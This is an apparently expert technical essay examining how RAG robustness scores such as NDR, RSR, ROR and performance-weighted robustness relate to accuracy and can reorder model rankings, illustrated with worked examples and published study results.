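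This half of the table is the better guide to how a robustness score would behave in RAG, because an unrelated sentence in a question is somewhat like an irrelevant document in a prompt, whereas jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. But AdvGLUE scores are accuracies on altered questions, and a model that can't answer the original question will seldom answer the altered one. A measure of how far accuracy falls when questions are altered might show a weaker correlation.

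Newer models show the same broad pattern. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six tests, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the random characters in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis.

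They support this with a comparison to chance. If a model with accuracy a succeeded independently on each presentation of a question, it would be right on all 24 with probability a²⁴, which is 0.29 at 95% accuracy and below 0.01 at 80%. On the film reviews, real models gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of questions, against 33% to 54% expected by chance. However, the chance calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. A model that always succeeds on 95 easy questions and always fails on 5 hard ones would be much more consistent than chance predicts, so the comparison mainly shows that errors cluster on particular questions.

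The figure of 92.4% also mixes differences between models with differences between tests. It comes from 54 model-test pairs, and about 87% of the variation in performance (calculated from the study's table of scores) is between tests. Average performance was 97% on film reviews and 45% on graduate-level science. The study therefore shows that models are steadier on easy tests than on hard ones. A buyer wants to know whether the more accurate of two models is also steadier on the same test, and there is less evidence for that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on a test of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

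Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reprint scores for 14 models on two sets of questions about data tables, so each test can be examined separately. Robustness on these sets is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on a question, so a model that is wrong every time gets a high robustness score. On the easier set, the Pearson correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98, but it drops to about 0.6 among the nine models within six points of the leader. On the harder set, which uses financial data, the correlation is −0.11, almost entirely because of Llama-3.1-8B, which had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness (0.63). Without that model, the correlation is 0.61.

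*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) corrects for mixed groups by subtracting each group's average before calculating correlations. Ordinary accuracy then correlated only weakly with other measures of reliability, and had a weak negative correlation with resistance to deliberate attacks.

Capability thus predicts robustness well across models of very different quality, but less well among close competitors, where buyers need the most help. None of these studies varied the retrieved documents, so their findings apply to RAG only by analogy.

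### What accuracy leaves unexplained

A high correlation is compatible with robustness being a separate property, provided that the property is whatever accuracy fails to predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, worked this idea out with 204 ImageNet models. They call it effective robustness. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy under changed conditions. The researcher fits a curve β to the results of ordinary models, so that β(x) is the accuracy under changed conditions that one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. Then:

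effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. Suppose the curve predicts 0.70 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The first model's effective robustness is then +0.05, because it does better than its standard accuracy would suggest, and the second's is −0.04, because it does worse.

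A user facing the changed conditions should still choose the second model, because 0.76 is more than 0.75. Effective robustness is most useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method adds anything beyond a general gain in accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method produces in a given model. Some models trained to resist deliberate attacks show why both measures are needed. On a test that scores the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points above the curve. For the ResNet-50 models among them, however, the training had lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. They were robust for their standard accuracy, but the training had lowered that accuracy so much that users would have been better off without it.

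The small residuals give some support to reporting accuracy alone. On the reconstruction of ImageNet, standard accuracy predicted the new accuracy of the 78 ordinary models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Among the more accurate models, the three furthest above the curve were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points above it. All three had learned from much larger collections of images, but another model that had access to 300 million extra images was 0.23 points below the curve.

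A RAG tester could apply the method by plotting each model's accuracy with good documents against its accuracy with poor ones, fitting a curve, and reporting how far each model falls from it. The results would depend on which models the tester included. With 78 models the curve is well determined, but with the 11 that Cao and colleagues tested, one unusual model could shift it and change the scores of the other ten. The three scores they proposed (NDR, RSR and ROR) do not adjust for what accuracy predicts, so a high score may partly reflect accuracy.

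### Multiplying robustness by performance

Cao and colleagues saw a different problem with their scores. A model that gives the same wrong answer with no documents, with 5 and with 100, in any order, scores 1 on all three. To keep such a model from looking attractive, their revised paper adds performance-weighted robustness (PWR):

PWR = (NDR · RSR · ROR)^(1/3) × performance

The first factor is the geometric mean of the three scores, and performance is the same overall average as before. A model that is always wrong gets a PWR of 0, and a perfectly robust model gets a PWR equal to its performance. PWR is in effect average accuracy, lowered when the model is less robust.

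They used it to compare five ways of prompting. In one, called OwnKnow, the model first drafts an answer without documents, then sees that draft beside the retrieved documents. The draft usually makes the final answers a little steadier, but it can also keep the model from using what the documents say. Llama-3.3-70B stayed robust under OwnKnow but lost a great deal of performance, and its PWR fell sharply. GPT-5 performed almost equally well with OwnKnow and ordinary prompting, but it was more robust with OwnKnow and so had a higher PWR there.

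Only GPT-5's result shows PWR adding information beyond accuracy, since Llama's average score already showed the fall in its performance. It isn't clear that this added information helps. By the expected-score argument, two set-ups with the same average accuracy are equally useful to a user for whom all errors are equally bad. An operator who can choose the retrieval size may even get worse results by following PWR. Cao and colleagues report that, at the best retrieval size for each set-up, every model outside the Claude family performed worse with OwnKnow than with ordinary prompting. PWR uses the average over all sizes, so it gives weight to sizes the operator would never use.

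The product also counts some failures twice. If a model answers correctly with 5 documents and wrongly with 10, the error lowers both performance and RSR. Double counting can be deliberate, as it was for the staff who had learned to trust certain answers, but then the added weight should reflect the extra harm. In PWR, the multiplication sets the weight instead. For a model with a robustness factor of 0.85 and a performance of 0.70, one more point of robustness raises PWR as much as 0.82 points of performance (0.70/0.85). A buyer who ranks models by PWR accepts this trade-off, probably without knowing it.

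The geometric mean in the robustness factor gives NDR, RSR and ROR equal weight, which may not suit the operator either. RSR is irrelevant to a system that always retrieves ten documents. A model with an NDR of 0.95, an RSR of 0.70 and an ROR of 0.85 has a geometric mean of 0.83, as does a model that scores 0.83 on all three, but the first model's low RSR would make it a bad choice for an operator who plans to retrieve more documents.

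### How the weights decide the ranking

Take model E, with a robustness of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, and model F, with a robustness of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.78. Several reasonable ways of combining the two figures disagree about which model is better:

| Rule | Model E | Model F | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness × accuracy | 0.630 | 0.624 | E |
| √robustness × accuracy | 0.664 | 0.698 | F |
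| Plain average | 0.800 | 0.790 | E |
| Average with accuracy counted twice | 0.767 | 0.787 | F |
| Accuracy alone | 0.700 | 0.780 | F |

Raising robustness to a power sets its weight. A power of 1 gives the product, and a power of 0 gives accuracy alone. The two models tie at a power of about 0.92, so weighting robustness slightly less than PWR does puts model F ahead. Cao and colleagues explain why they include performance in the score but give no reason for this particular weight.

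A column's influence on a ranking also depends on how much the models differ in it. Because all 11 models scored above 0.75 on the three measures, the robustness factor can raise one model's PWR relative to another's by at most a third (1/0.75 = 1.33). If performance varies more than that, the PWR ranking will largely repeat the performance ranking, but if the models perform about equally well, small differences in robustness will decide their order.

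The Brier score, a well-known measure of how good a model's confidence estimates are, shows how closely a combined score can track accuracy. It averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, and it is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared chat models on MMLU and found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better), but only 0.201 between accuracy and calibration error measured separately. Someone who used the Brier score to look for the best-calibrated model would mostly have found the most accurate one. PWR could mislead in the same way if a reader took it for a measure of robustness.

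The penalty for wrong answers also has a weight, but an operator can estimate it by comparing the cost of a wrong answer, such as a refund, with the cost of a refusal, such as a call to a human agent. There is no similar way to estimate what a point of ROR is worth, because ROR doesn't count any event that leaves a user worse off.

### When a single score is still needed

Some decisions require a single score. Cao and colleagues tested 49 combinations of model and prompting strategy, and an operator who also varied the retriever, the number of documents and their order would have thousands. No one can compare that many by eye on both accuracy and robustness, and a program that searches through them needs a single quantity to maximise. Competition organisers also need a single score to pick a winner, as do public leaderboards to rank their entries.

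If the operator knows the cost of errors, the best single score is the expected cost, with a penalty for each wrong answer and, if users rely on existing answers, an extra penalty for each correct one that retrieval makes wrong. An operator who can't estimate the cost of losing a correct answer can often still set a limit on how many are lost. The program could then discard every set-up that loses more than, say, 5% of previously correct answers, and pick the most accurate of the rest. The limit is also a judgement, but a manager can understand and dispute it more easily than an exponent.

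If one model leads on both accuracy and robustness, it ranks first under any rule that rewards both, so no weighting is needed. When one model is more accurate and another more robust, a combined score is of little use without its parts. A PWR of 0.63 could belong to a model with a robustness of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, or to one with a robustness of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the second model gives 20 more correct answers per hundred questions.

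## How far robustness scores depend on accuracy

A robustness score is worth reporting only if readers couldn't work it out from the accuracy score. The correlations found for image classifiers and reworded prompts can't establish whether this is true for RAG, but much of the answer follows from the formulas for the scores. Some robustness scores are the same quantity as accuracy, and accuracy limits the values that others can take.

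### The baseline inside the no-degradation rate

Suppose a tester scores every answer as right or wrong. An answer with retrieval can then be worse than the answer without it only if the model was right without it. Let b be the no-retrieval baseline and L the loss rate. A fraction b of the questions can get worse and a fraction L of these do, so the no-degradation rate is

NDR = 1 − b · L

If the test covers several retrieval sizes and orders, L is the average loss rate over all of them.

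| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (b) | 30% | 70% |
| Loss rate (L) | 20% | 10% |
| Correct answers lost per 100 questions | 6 | 7 |
| NDR | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With retrieval, model H keeps 90% of the correct answers it gave without retrieval and model G keeps 80%, yet model G has the higher NDR because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Even if retrieval turned all of model G's correct answers wrong, its NDR would be 0.70.

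In the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was more robust than the 70B version, although larger models usually performed better. Most of the difference came from NDR. They attributed it to larger models answering more questions correctly without retrieval, which gives retrieval a higher baseline to beat, and they advised caution about adding retrieval to models with extensive knowledge. That advice makes sense if the concern is how many answers retrieval spoils, which b · L measures. But the result doesn't show that documents mislead larger models more easily, since a higher b lowers NDR even if L stays the same.

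The same paper reports that Mistral-Large lost its correct answer on about 14% of questions when retrieval was added. That would be a loss rate of 28% if the model's accuracy without retrieval were 50%, but 20% if it were 70%.

NDR also has a direct link to accuracy with retrieval. Every answer that is right with retrieval passes the test, and so does every answer that is wrong both times:

NDR = accuracy with retrieval + share of questions wrong both times

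NDR can therefore never be lower than accuracy with retrieval. Retrieval size robustness (RSR) has a similar lower bound. An answer at a larger size passes if it is right, or if the model was also wrong at every smaller size, so RSR is at least as high as the average accuracy across all sizes except the smallest. These lower bounds explain some of the high robustness that surprised Cao and colleagues.

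### Credit for wrong answers

Cao and colleagues introduced performance-weighted robustness because a model that is always wrong scores 1 on all three measures. A model that is sometimes right also gets full credit on each question it always fails, because every comparison in NDR and RSR becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and the standard deviation in retrieval order robustness (ROR) is 0.

Models A and B from the earlier example both answered 70 of 100 questions correctly with retrieval. Model A's NDR is 0.98 because the score counts those 70 questions plus 28 that it got wrong both with and without retrieval. Model B's is 0.85 because it had only 15 questions of the second kind. So retrieval turned 13 fewer right answers into wrong ones for model A, but model A also had 13 more questions that it couldn't answer either way. The NDR scores alone give no reason to emphasize the first difference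 over the second.

ROR has limits of its own. With three document orders and right-or-wrong scoring, a case scores 1 if the results agree and about 0.06 if they split two against one. If d is the share of cases with a split, then

ROR = 1 − 0.943 · d

An ROR of 0.90 therefore means that document order changed the result in about 10.6% of cases. This conversion applies only to tests with three orders. A model with a 50% chance of being right in each order would average an ROR of 0.50 in a test with two orders and 0.29 in a test with three, so ROR scores from tests with different numbers of orders are not comparable.

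High or low accuracy limits how far ROR can fall. Every split includes at least one wrong answer out of three, so a model with 90% accuracy can have splits in at most 30% of cases, and its ROR can't fall below 0.72. The same limit applies at 10% accuracy, because every split also includes at least one right answer. ROR can fall to 0.06 only when accuracy is between one third and two thirds.

Robustness depends on accuracy in a different way when scores are fractional, as with word overlap on the WixQA support questions. Suppose one answer scores 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 in the three orders and another scores 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The scores vary by the same proportion, but ROR is 0.95 for the first answer and 0.51 for the second. Low scores have little room to vary, so a model whose long answers are uniformly poor will seem robust.

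ROR also compares only scores, not the answers themselves. If a model names a different wrong actor for each of three document orders, its ROR for that question is 1. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the answers to keep robustness as independent of performance as possible. By their measure, this model would score 0 on the question, while a model that repeated one wrong name every time would still score 1.

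### Reporting losses and gains separately

The simplest way to remove the baseline from NDR is to report the loss rate itself. The gain rate G covers the rest of the questions, and together the two rates account for the whole of accuracy with retrieval:

accuracy with retrieval = b(1 − L) + (1 − b)G

A model that is always wrong no longer looks perfect. Its gain rate is 0, and its loss rate is undefined because it has no correct answers to lose.

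*Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of question-answering systems that draft an answer and may then revise it, shows why it helps to report corrected and spoiled drafts separately. With a retriever called DPR, revising every draft corrected 9.32% of them and spoiled 3.05%, raising accuracy by 6.27 points. Other retrieval set-ups corrected as many as 13.42% of drafts, but the share spoiled stayed between 3.05% and 3.33%. A reader who saw only the rise in accuracy might have assumed that better retrieval also spoiled fewer drafts.

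Some researchers add improvements and losses together. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) scores models by the share of programming tasks on which a reworded prompt changed the result, for better or worse. Model A would score 14% and model B 40%. This score shows how often results change, which a net drop can hide, but it does not separate improvements from losses, and most users care about that difference.

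Separate loss and gain rates are less precise because each is calculated from only part of the test set. In a test of 500 questions, model G's loss rate depends on the 150 that it answered correctly without retrieval. The 95% margin of error on a loss rate of 20% is then more than 6 points, compared with about 3.5 points for a 20% rate measured on all 500 questions. For model H, the gain rate is the less precise one, because it depends on only 150 questions.

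Two models' loss rates are also calculated over different questions. Model H starts with correct answers to 350 of the 500 questions and loses 35 of them, a rate of 10%. Suppose that model J starts with correct answers to only the 150 easiest questions and loses 9 of them, a rate of 6%. Model H also starts with correct answers to these 150 but loses only 6 of them (4%). Its other 29 losses are among 200 harder questions that model J couldn't answer. Model H therefore has the higher overall loss rate, even though it is more robust on the questions where the two can be compared.

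The tester can avoid this by calculating loss rates only on questions all the models know. That makes the sample smaller still, and adding a weak model to the comparison changes every model's score. Changing the retriever can cause the same problem even when the model stays the same. In *Return or Revise?*, when no retrieved passage contained the reference answer, revision spoiled 16.5% of correct drafts with DPR and 21.1% after reranking. But reranking changes which questions lack such a passage, and the remaining ones may be harder, so the higher rate needn't mean reranking made the model easier to mislead.

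### Robustness as correctness under altered inputs

NDR, RSR and ROR compare a model with its own results under other conditions. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, instead set a fixed standard for each answer, which depends on what the model knows and what the documents contain:

| | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right without documents | Give the correct answer | Give the correct answer |
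| Model is wrong without documents | Give the correct answer | Reply "no such info" |

They report four scores, each of which is the share of answers that meet the standard:

- Query robustness uses the document that contains the answer and alters the question, by adding typing errors, synonyms, different grammar or irrelevant information.
- Document robustness keeps the original question and alters the document, for instance by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back.
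- Real-world retrieval robustness pairs the original question with the top three documents found by each of three embedding models.
- Overall robustness covers every combination of question and document, including the unaltered ones.

The questions come from company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, most of them recent enough that models are unlikely to have memorised the contents. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from these documents, each fact being two entities and a relation between them, and linked the facts into a network. They then generated questions from single facts and from groups of connected facts, and used Claude 3.5 Haiku to remove poor ones, which left 48,322. They tested nine models on 6,000 of these questions, half of which needed several facts to answer.

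An answer counted as correct if its text matched the reference, or if the two had an embedding similarity above 0.9. This test may be loose for financial questions, because two different figures can have similar embeddings.

| Model | Query | Document | Real-world retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
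| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |

The query column measures plain accuracy. Its documents always contain the answer, so a model must answer correctly to score, whether or not it already knew the answer. GPT-4.1's score of 0.645 means it answered 64.5% of the altered questions correctly with the right document in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that altering the question mattered less than altering the document, so these scores should be close to accuracy on the original questions.

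RARE's standard depends on what the model already knew only when the documents lack the answer. In those cases it gives credit for declining to answer, which ordinary accuracy doesn't, but the scores average this credit together with credit for correct answers. A model that always gives a wrong answer scores 0 on all four RARE measures but 1 on NDR, RSR and ROR.

The models scored lower on questions that needed several facts than on questions that needed one, as expected of a measure of correctness. NDR could easily be higher on the harder questions, because a model answers fewer of them correctly to begin with and so has fewer correct answers to lose. The RARE scores should therefore follow accuracy more closely than NDR does, but this is inferred from the scoring rules because the table doesn't report ordinary accuracy.

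The prompt also conflicts with the standard, because it instructed models to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if the question was unrelated to them. A model that could answer correctly without the documents will decline if it follows the prompt and the answer is not in them, and the standard counts this as a failure. Some of the weakness in document robustness may therefore come from following the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini were weakest on real-world retrieval, so Zeng and colleagues are also too broad in calling document robustness the weak point of every model.

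### Absolute and relative drops

Many researchers measure robustness by how far accuracy falls, but they don't all calculate the fall in the same way. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such measures, defines an accuracy drop as either an absolute or a percentage difference. A "20% drop" from an accuracy of 60% could therefore leave 40% or 48%.

The choice can decide which of two models looks more robust. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, gave five models multiple-choice questions with documents that they had deliberately corrupted. In one condition the documents asserted a wrong answer, at three levels of severity. The averages over the three levels for two of the models are:

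| | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without documents | 77.1% | 42.3% | |
| Accuracy with contradicting documents | 65.0% | 31.7% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Absolute drop | 12.1 points | 10.6 points | Llama |
| Relative drop | 15.7% | 25.1% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Increase in wrong answers | 53% | 18% | Llama |

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for dividing the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but the first loses 6.25% of its accuracy and the second 8.33%. However, the first model's errors grow by a quarter (from 20% to 25%) and the second's by only an eighth (from 40% to 45%). Dividing by the starting accuracy suits someone who cares about keeping correct answers, but someone who has to deal with the errors might reasonably divide by the starting error rate and conclude that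 the second model is more robust.

If the documents produce no gains, the absolute drop in accuracy equals b · L, which is 1 − NDR, and the relative drop equals the loss rate, L. Any gains reduce both drops.

A robustness score also depends on the baseline from which the drop is measured. Yang and colleagues use accuracy with clean documents, which was 99.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 98.6% for Llama. From that baseline, accuracy fell by 34.9 points for DeepSeek R1 and 66.9 points for Llama, so DeepSeek R1 is clearly more robust by this measure. But all five models scored between 98.6% and 100% with clean documents, so the drop is close to 100 minus accuracy with corrupted documents and will rank the models in almost the same order as that accuracy does.

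Low starting scores make any drop hard to interpret. With four options per question, a model that knew 23% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score about 42%, as Llama did without documents. Nearly half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and documents could change those without overriding anything the model knew. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which tests mathematical reasoning with reworded problems, notes that a rise in accuracy after rewording doesn't show that a model is robust if its accuracy was low to begin with.

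Averaging per-question relative drops can also mislead. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a rise in score from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%, while the opposite fall counts as 87.5%, so one large improvement can cancel eight equally large failures. If the original score is 0 and the new one is higher, the relative drop is undefined, so with right-or-wrong scoring the average excludes every question whose answer changed from wrong to right.

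Measuring robustness by the absolute drop in accuracy puts strong models at a disadvantage because their scores have further to fall, but in practice they often fall less. *None of the Others* (2025) altered multiple-choice questions so that "none of the others" became the correct option, and found a substantial negative correlation between original accuracy and the size of the drop. The correlation was not statistically significant on the English version of MMLU, one of the question sets, so accuracy did not reliably predict how far a given model would fall.

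### What two accuracy figures leave open

To see which scores can add information, hold both accuracy figures fixed and ask whether the score can still change. With a baseline of 60% and an accuracy of 70% with retrieval, the possible values are:

| Score | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Absolute change | +10 points |
| Relative change | +16.7% |
| NDR | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Loss rate | 0% to 50% |
| Gain rate | 25% to 100% |
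| ROR, with three orders averaging 70% | 0.15 to 1.00 |

A reader who has both accuracy figures can calculate either kind of drop, so a separate column for it adds no information. The query score in RARE is itself an accuracy figure, so it is as useful as any other accuracy measured under a new condition. NDR, the loss and gain rates, RSR and ROR can all add information that average accuracy leaves out, because they depend on which questions the model got right under each condition.

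As models become more accurate, robustness scores can add less information beyond accuracy. If a model's accuracy is 90% without retrieval and 95% with it, NDR must lie between 0.95 and 1, and the loss rate can't exceed 5.6%. If accuracy averages 95% over three orders of the retrieved passages, ROR is at least 0.86.

One extra column is enough to report robustness for a single retrieval setting. For example, a reader can work out model B's losses, gains and NDR from its two accuracy figures and its loss rate. RSR and ROR need their own columns because they compare retrieval settings.

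## Whether rankings differ with ordinary retrieval

The formulas allow robustness and accuracy to rank models differently, but only test results can show whether they do. In ordinary retrieval, nobody has falsified the documents, but errors can still come from a search that missed the answer or returned it among many passages on similar topics.

### Eleven models in the first study

The first version of the paper by Cao and colleagues used 1,500 questions, with documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The 11 models were four sizes of Meta's Llama, two Command models from Cohere, two models from Mistral, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model gave 1,500 answers without documents and 54,000 with documents under a single prompt, because each question was repeated for every combination of two retrievers, six retrieval sizes and three document orders.

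Cao and colleagues plotted each model's task performance against the geometric mean of its three robustness scores. The performance axis is marked from 0.3 to 0.7, but the robustness axis only from 0.84 to 0.92. Models that differed widely in accuracy therefore had similar robustness scores, so a difference of a point or two can move a model several places in the robustness ranking.

Llama-3-8B was more robust than the 70B version but less accurate, so ranking the two by robustness reverses their order by accuracy. Because most of the robustness gap came from the no-degradation rate (NDR), which falls as the baseline rises, ranking them by loss rate might change the order again.

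GPT-4o and o3-mini were more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at similar accuracy. Robustness breaks a tie here without reversing a ranking, which may be its most practical use, since a buyer who saw only accuracy would have no reason to prefer any of the three. How a buyer should read the gap depends on which robustness score produced it. When two models are equally accurate with retrieval, the one with the lower NDR got fewer questions wrong both with and without documents, so Sonnet's score could be lower because it answered more questions correctly without them. Retrieval size robustness (RSR) and retrieval order robustness (ROR) don't use the no-retrieval baseline, so a gap in either would be a better reason to avoid Sonnet in a system whose retrieval settings are likely to change. GPT-4o and o3-mini were nearly level on accuracy and robustness, so a buyer would have to choose between them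 on other grounds, such as price.

Mistral-Large was more accurate than o3-mini without retrieval and less accurate with it. This is also a reversal, but between two accuracy figures, so a developer whose system always retrieves doesn't need a robustness score to see that o3-mini is the better choice. Accuracy with retrieval already shows it. The result is a good reason not to choose a model for RAG based on its accuracy without retrieval, but it has little to do with how steady the models are when the number or order of documents changes. The oracle calculation, which keeps each model's best output, added about 12 points to both models, so o3-mini's lead would have been about the same if neither model had ever done worse with a larger or reordered set of documents.

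These comparisons cover four of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models. Cao and colleagues discussed these four because they were striking, so the comparisons show that reversals happen but not how often.

### Newer models and longer answers

The revised version has 1,891 samples from five datasets, or about 68,000 answers generated with documents for each model under each prompt. It covers newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.3-70B and the small Qwen-4B.

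The models' overall robustness scores, all above 0.75, are a poor measure of robustness on long answers. The WixQA support questions, on which RSR was only around 0.47, make up about a tenth of the samples. If every sample counts equally, a model with that score can reach 0.75 overall by averaging 0.78 on the other four datasets. A company building a support assistant, whose answers run to several sentences, should use the WixQA scores instead of the overall figure.

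The ranking of two models can also depend on the dataset. GPT-5 mini outscored the larger GPT-5 on MS MARCO, the set of Bing queries. That dataset supplies 26% of the samples, so the other datasets can easily outweigh a lead there. If a model led by 2 points on MS MARCO and trailed by 1 point on everything else, it would trail by about 0.2 points overall. Someone whose users type short web queries might still prefer that model.

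As in the first version, which used different models and questions, robustness is high on average when nobody has tampered with the documents, and the remaining failures reduce accuracy somewhat.

The comparisons between named models are less well supported. The revision tested newer models, so the results for the two Llamas, for Sonnet, and for Mistral-Large against o3-mini come only from the first version. GPT-5 mini's lead on MS MARCO resembles Llama-3-8B's lead over the larger Llama, but one dataset isn't enough to conclude that smaller models are generally more robust. Scores from the two versions also can't be combined into one ranking, since a model that scored 0.90 on the first set of questions might score 0.85 on the second without being any less robust.

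### The prompt as part of the model

Changing only the prompt can also reverse the order of two models. The OwnKnow prompt, with its draft answer, lowered the best performance of every model outside the Claude family. If a Claude model trailed a competitor by 2 points under the ordinary prompt, and the draft lowered the competitor's score by 3 points but left the Claude model's unchanged, the Claude model would lead by 1 point.

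Search tools have a larger effect, because a model that can decide whether to search may answer without reading anything, as GPT-5 did in about two thirds of cases. An answer given without documents can't be worse than the no-retrieval baseline, apart from random variation between runs, so NDR counts it as a success. If s is the share of cases in which the model searches, then

NDR = (1 − s) + s · NDR in the cases with a search

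Consider one model that searches as rarely as GPT-5 and another that searches as often as the Claude models. The other figures in this table are invented:

| | Searches rarely | Searches nearly always |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a search (s) | 33% | 99% |
| NDR in those cases | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| NDR over all cases | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The model that rarely searches gets the higher score, even though documents spoil its answers twice as often as the other model's when it reads them. The same thing happens with ROR, since reordering documents that the model never sees can't affect its answer.

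Skipping the search may still be sensible if the model can tell which questions it already answers correctly. But a model that skips the search on a question about last week's news misses a chance to improve its answer, and NDR doesn't record this. When a model has a search tool, its robustness score therefore depends on both how well it judges when to search and how well it reads the results. Its accuracy should be reported for the same set-up, because accuracy measured with documents placed directly in the prompt is the accuracy of a different system.

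A developer can also turn off a model's reasoning to save time and money, or pass documents in a tool response instead of in the user's message. A published ranking should include these choices along with the model's name, because an operator who chooses differently is in effect using an unranked system.

### How the number of documents can change the winner

In *RAGGED* (ICML 2025), Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues examined how the number of retrieved documents affects different models. They introduced a stability score, which measures how steady a model's performance is as that number changes, and a scalability score, which measures how well performance grows as the model gets more documents. They found that some models improve with more documents while others get worse, and concluded that the difference depends mainly on how well a model handles irrelevant material.

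Retrieval figures from a preprint of the study help to explain this. The researchers used about 12,300 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical set. For the Google queries in Natural Questions, a neural retriever called ColBERT found the relevant paragraph this often:

| Documents retrieved | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant paragraph found | 12.3% | 18.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

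Retrieving five documents instead of one raises the chance of finding the right paragraph by 13.4 points, more than 3 points per extra document. Retrieving 50 instead of 20 raises it by 3.7 points, about 0.1 per extra document. Almost all of those 30 extra documents are irrelevant, so how much a model benefits from them depends on how well it can still pick out the right paragraph.

If r is the share of questions for which the search finds the paragraph, u the model's accuracy on those questions and v its accuracy on the rest, then

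accuracy = r · u + (1 − r) · v

A larger retrieval size raises r and may lower u. Suppose that model M answers 80% of questions correctly when the paragraph is among 5 documents, but only 75%, 65% and 55% when it is among 10, 20 and 50. Model P answers 68% correctly at every size. Both get 10% right when the paragraph is missing. With ColBERT's figures for r, their accuracy would be:

| Documents retrieved | Model M | Model P | Leader |
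|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.0% | 24.9% | M |
| 10 | 30.9% | 28.6% | M |
| 20 | 31.0% | 32.1% | P |
| 50 | 28.8% | 34.2% | P |
| Average | 29.7% | 30.0% | P |

A tester who retrieved 5 or 10 documents would recommend model M, and one who retrieved 20 or 50 would recommend model P. The models have almost the same average over the four sizes, a measure similar to the mean performance that Cao and colleagues report, but they are more than 5 points apart at 50 documents. When each model is compared at its own best size, model P leads by 3.2 points, but only an operator who can put 50 documents into each prompt would get this advantage.

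Accuracy at each retrieval size would show this reversal without a robustness score. RSR is more useful to an operator who has tested a model at 5 documents and wants to know whether retrieving more would make correct answers wrong.

### Which models improved with more documents

The first preprint of *RAGGED*, from March 2024, compared two Google models, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2, with two sizes of Llama 2. The FLAN models are encoder-decoders, which process the whole input with one network and write the answer with another. The Llama models use a single network for both, as most current language models do. The FLAN models improved steadily with more documents, while the Llama 2 models could use fewer than five effectively. Adding documents beyond five therefore favoured the FLAN models, though it would change the ranking only where the Llama models had started with a small enough lead.

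Later work on the study added Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. All these models are several generations old, so the results are more useful as evidence that models can respond to k in opposite ways than as a guide to which current model to use.

The set-up may also have made the FLAN models look steadier than they were. To fit each model's input limit, the researchers cut the retrieved text to about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for FLAN models, 4,000 for Llama 2 and 8,000 for Llama 3. If a paragraph takes up 100 tokens, a FLAN model receives about 20 paragraphs, whether the retriever returned 20 or 50. Its performance can't fall after that point because its prompt no longer changes. Llama 2 would keep receiving new, mostly irrelevant paragraphs up to about the fortieth. A fairer comparison of stability would give every model the same text, kept short enough to fit the smallest input limit.

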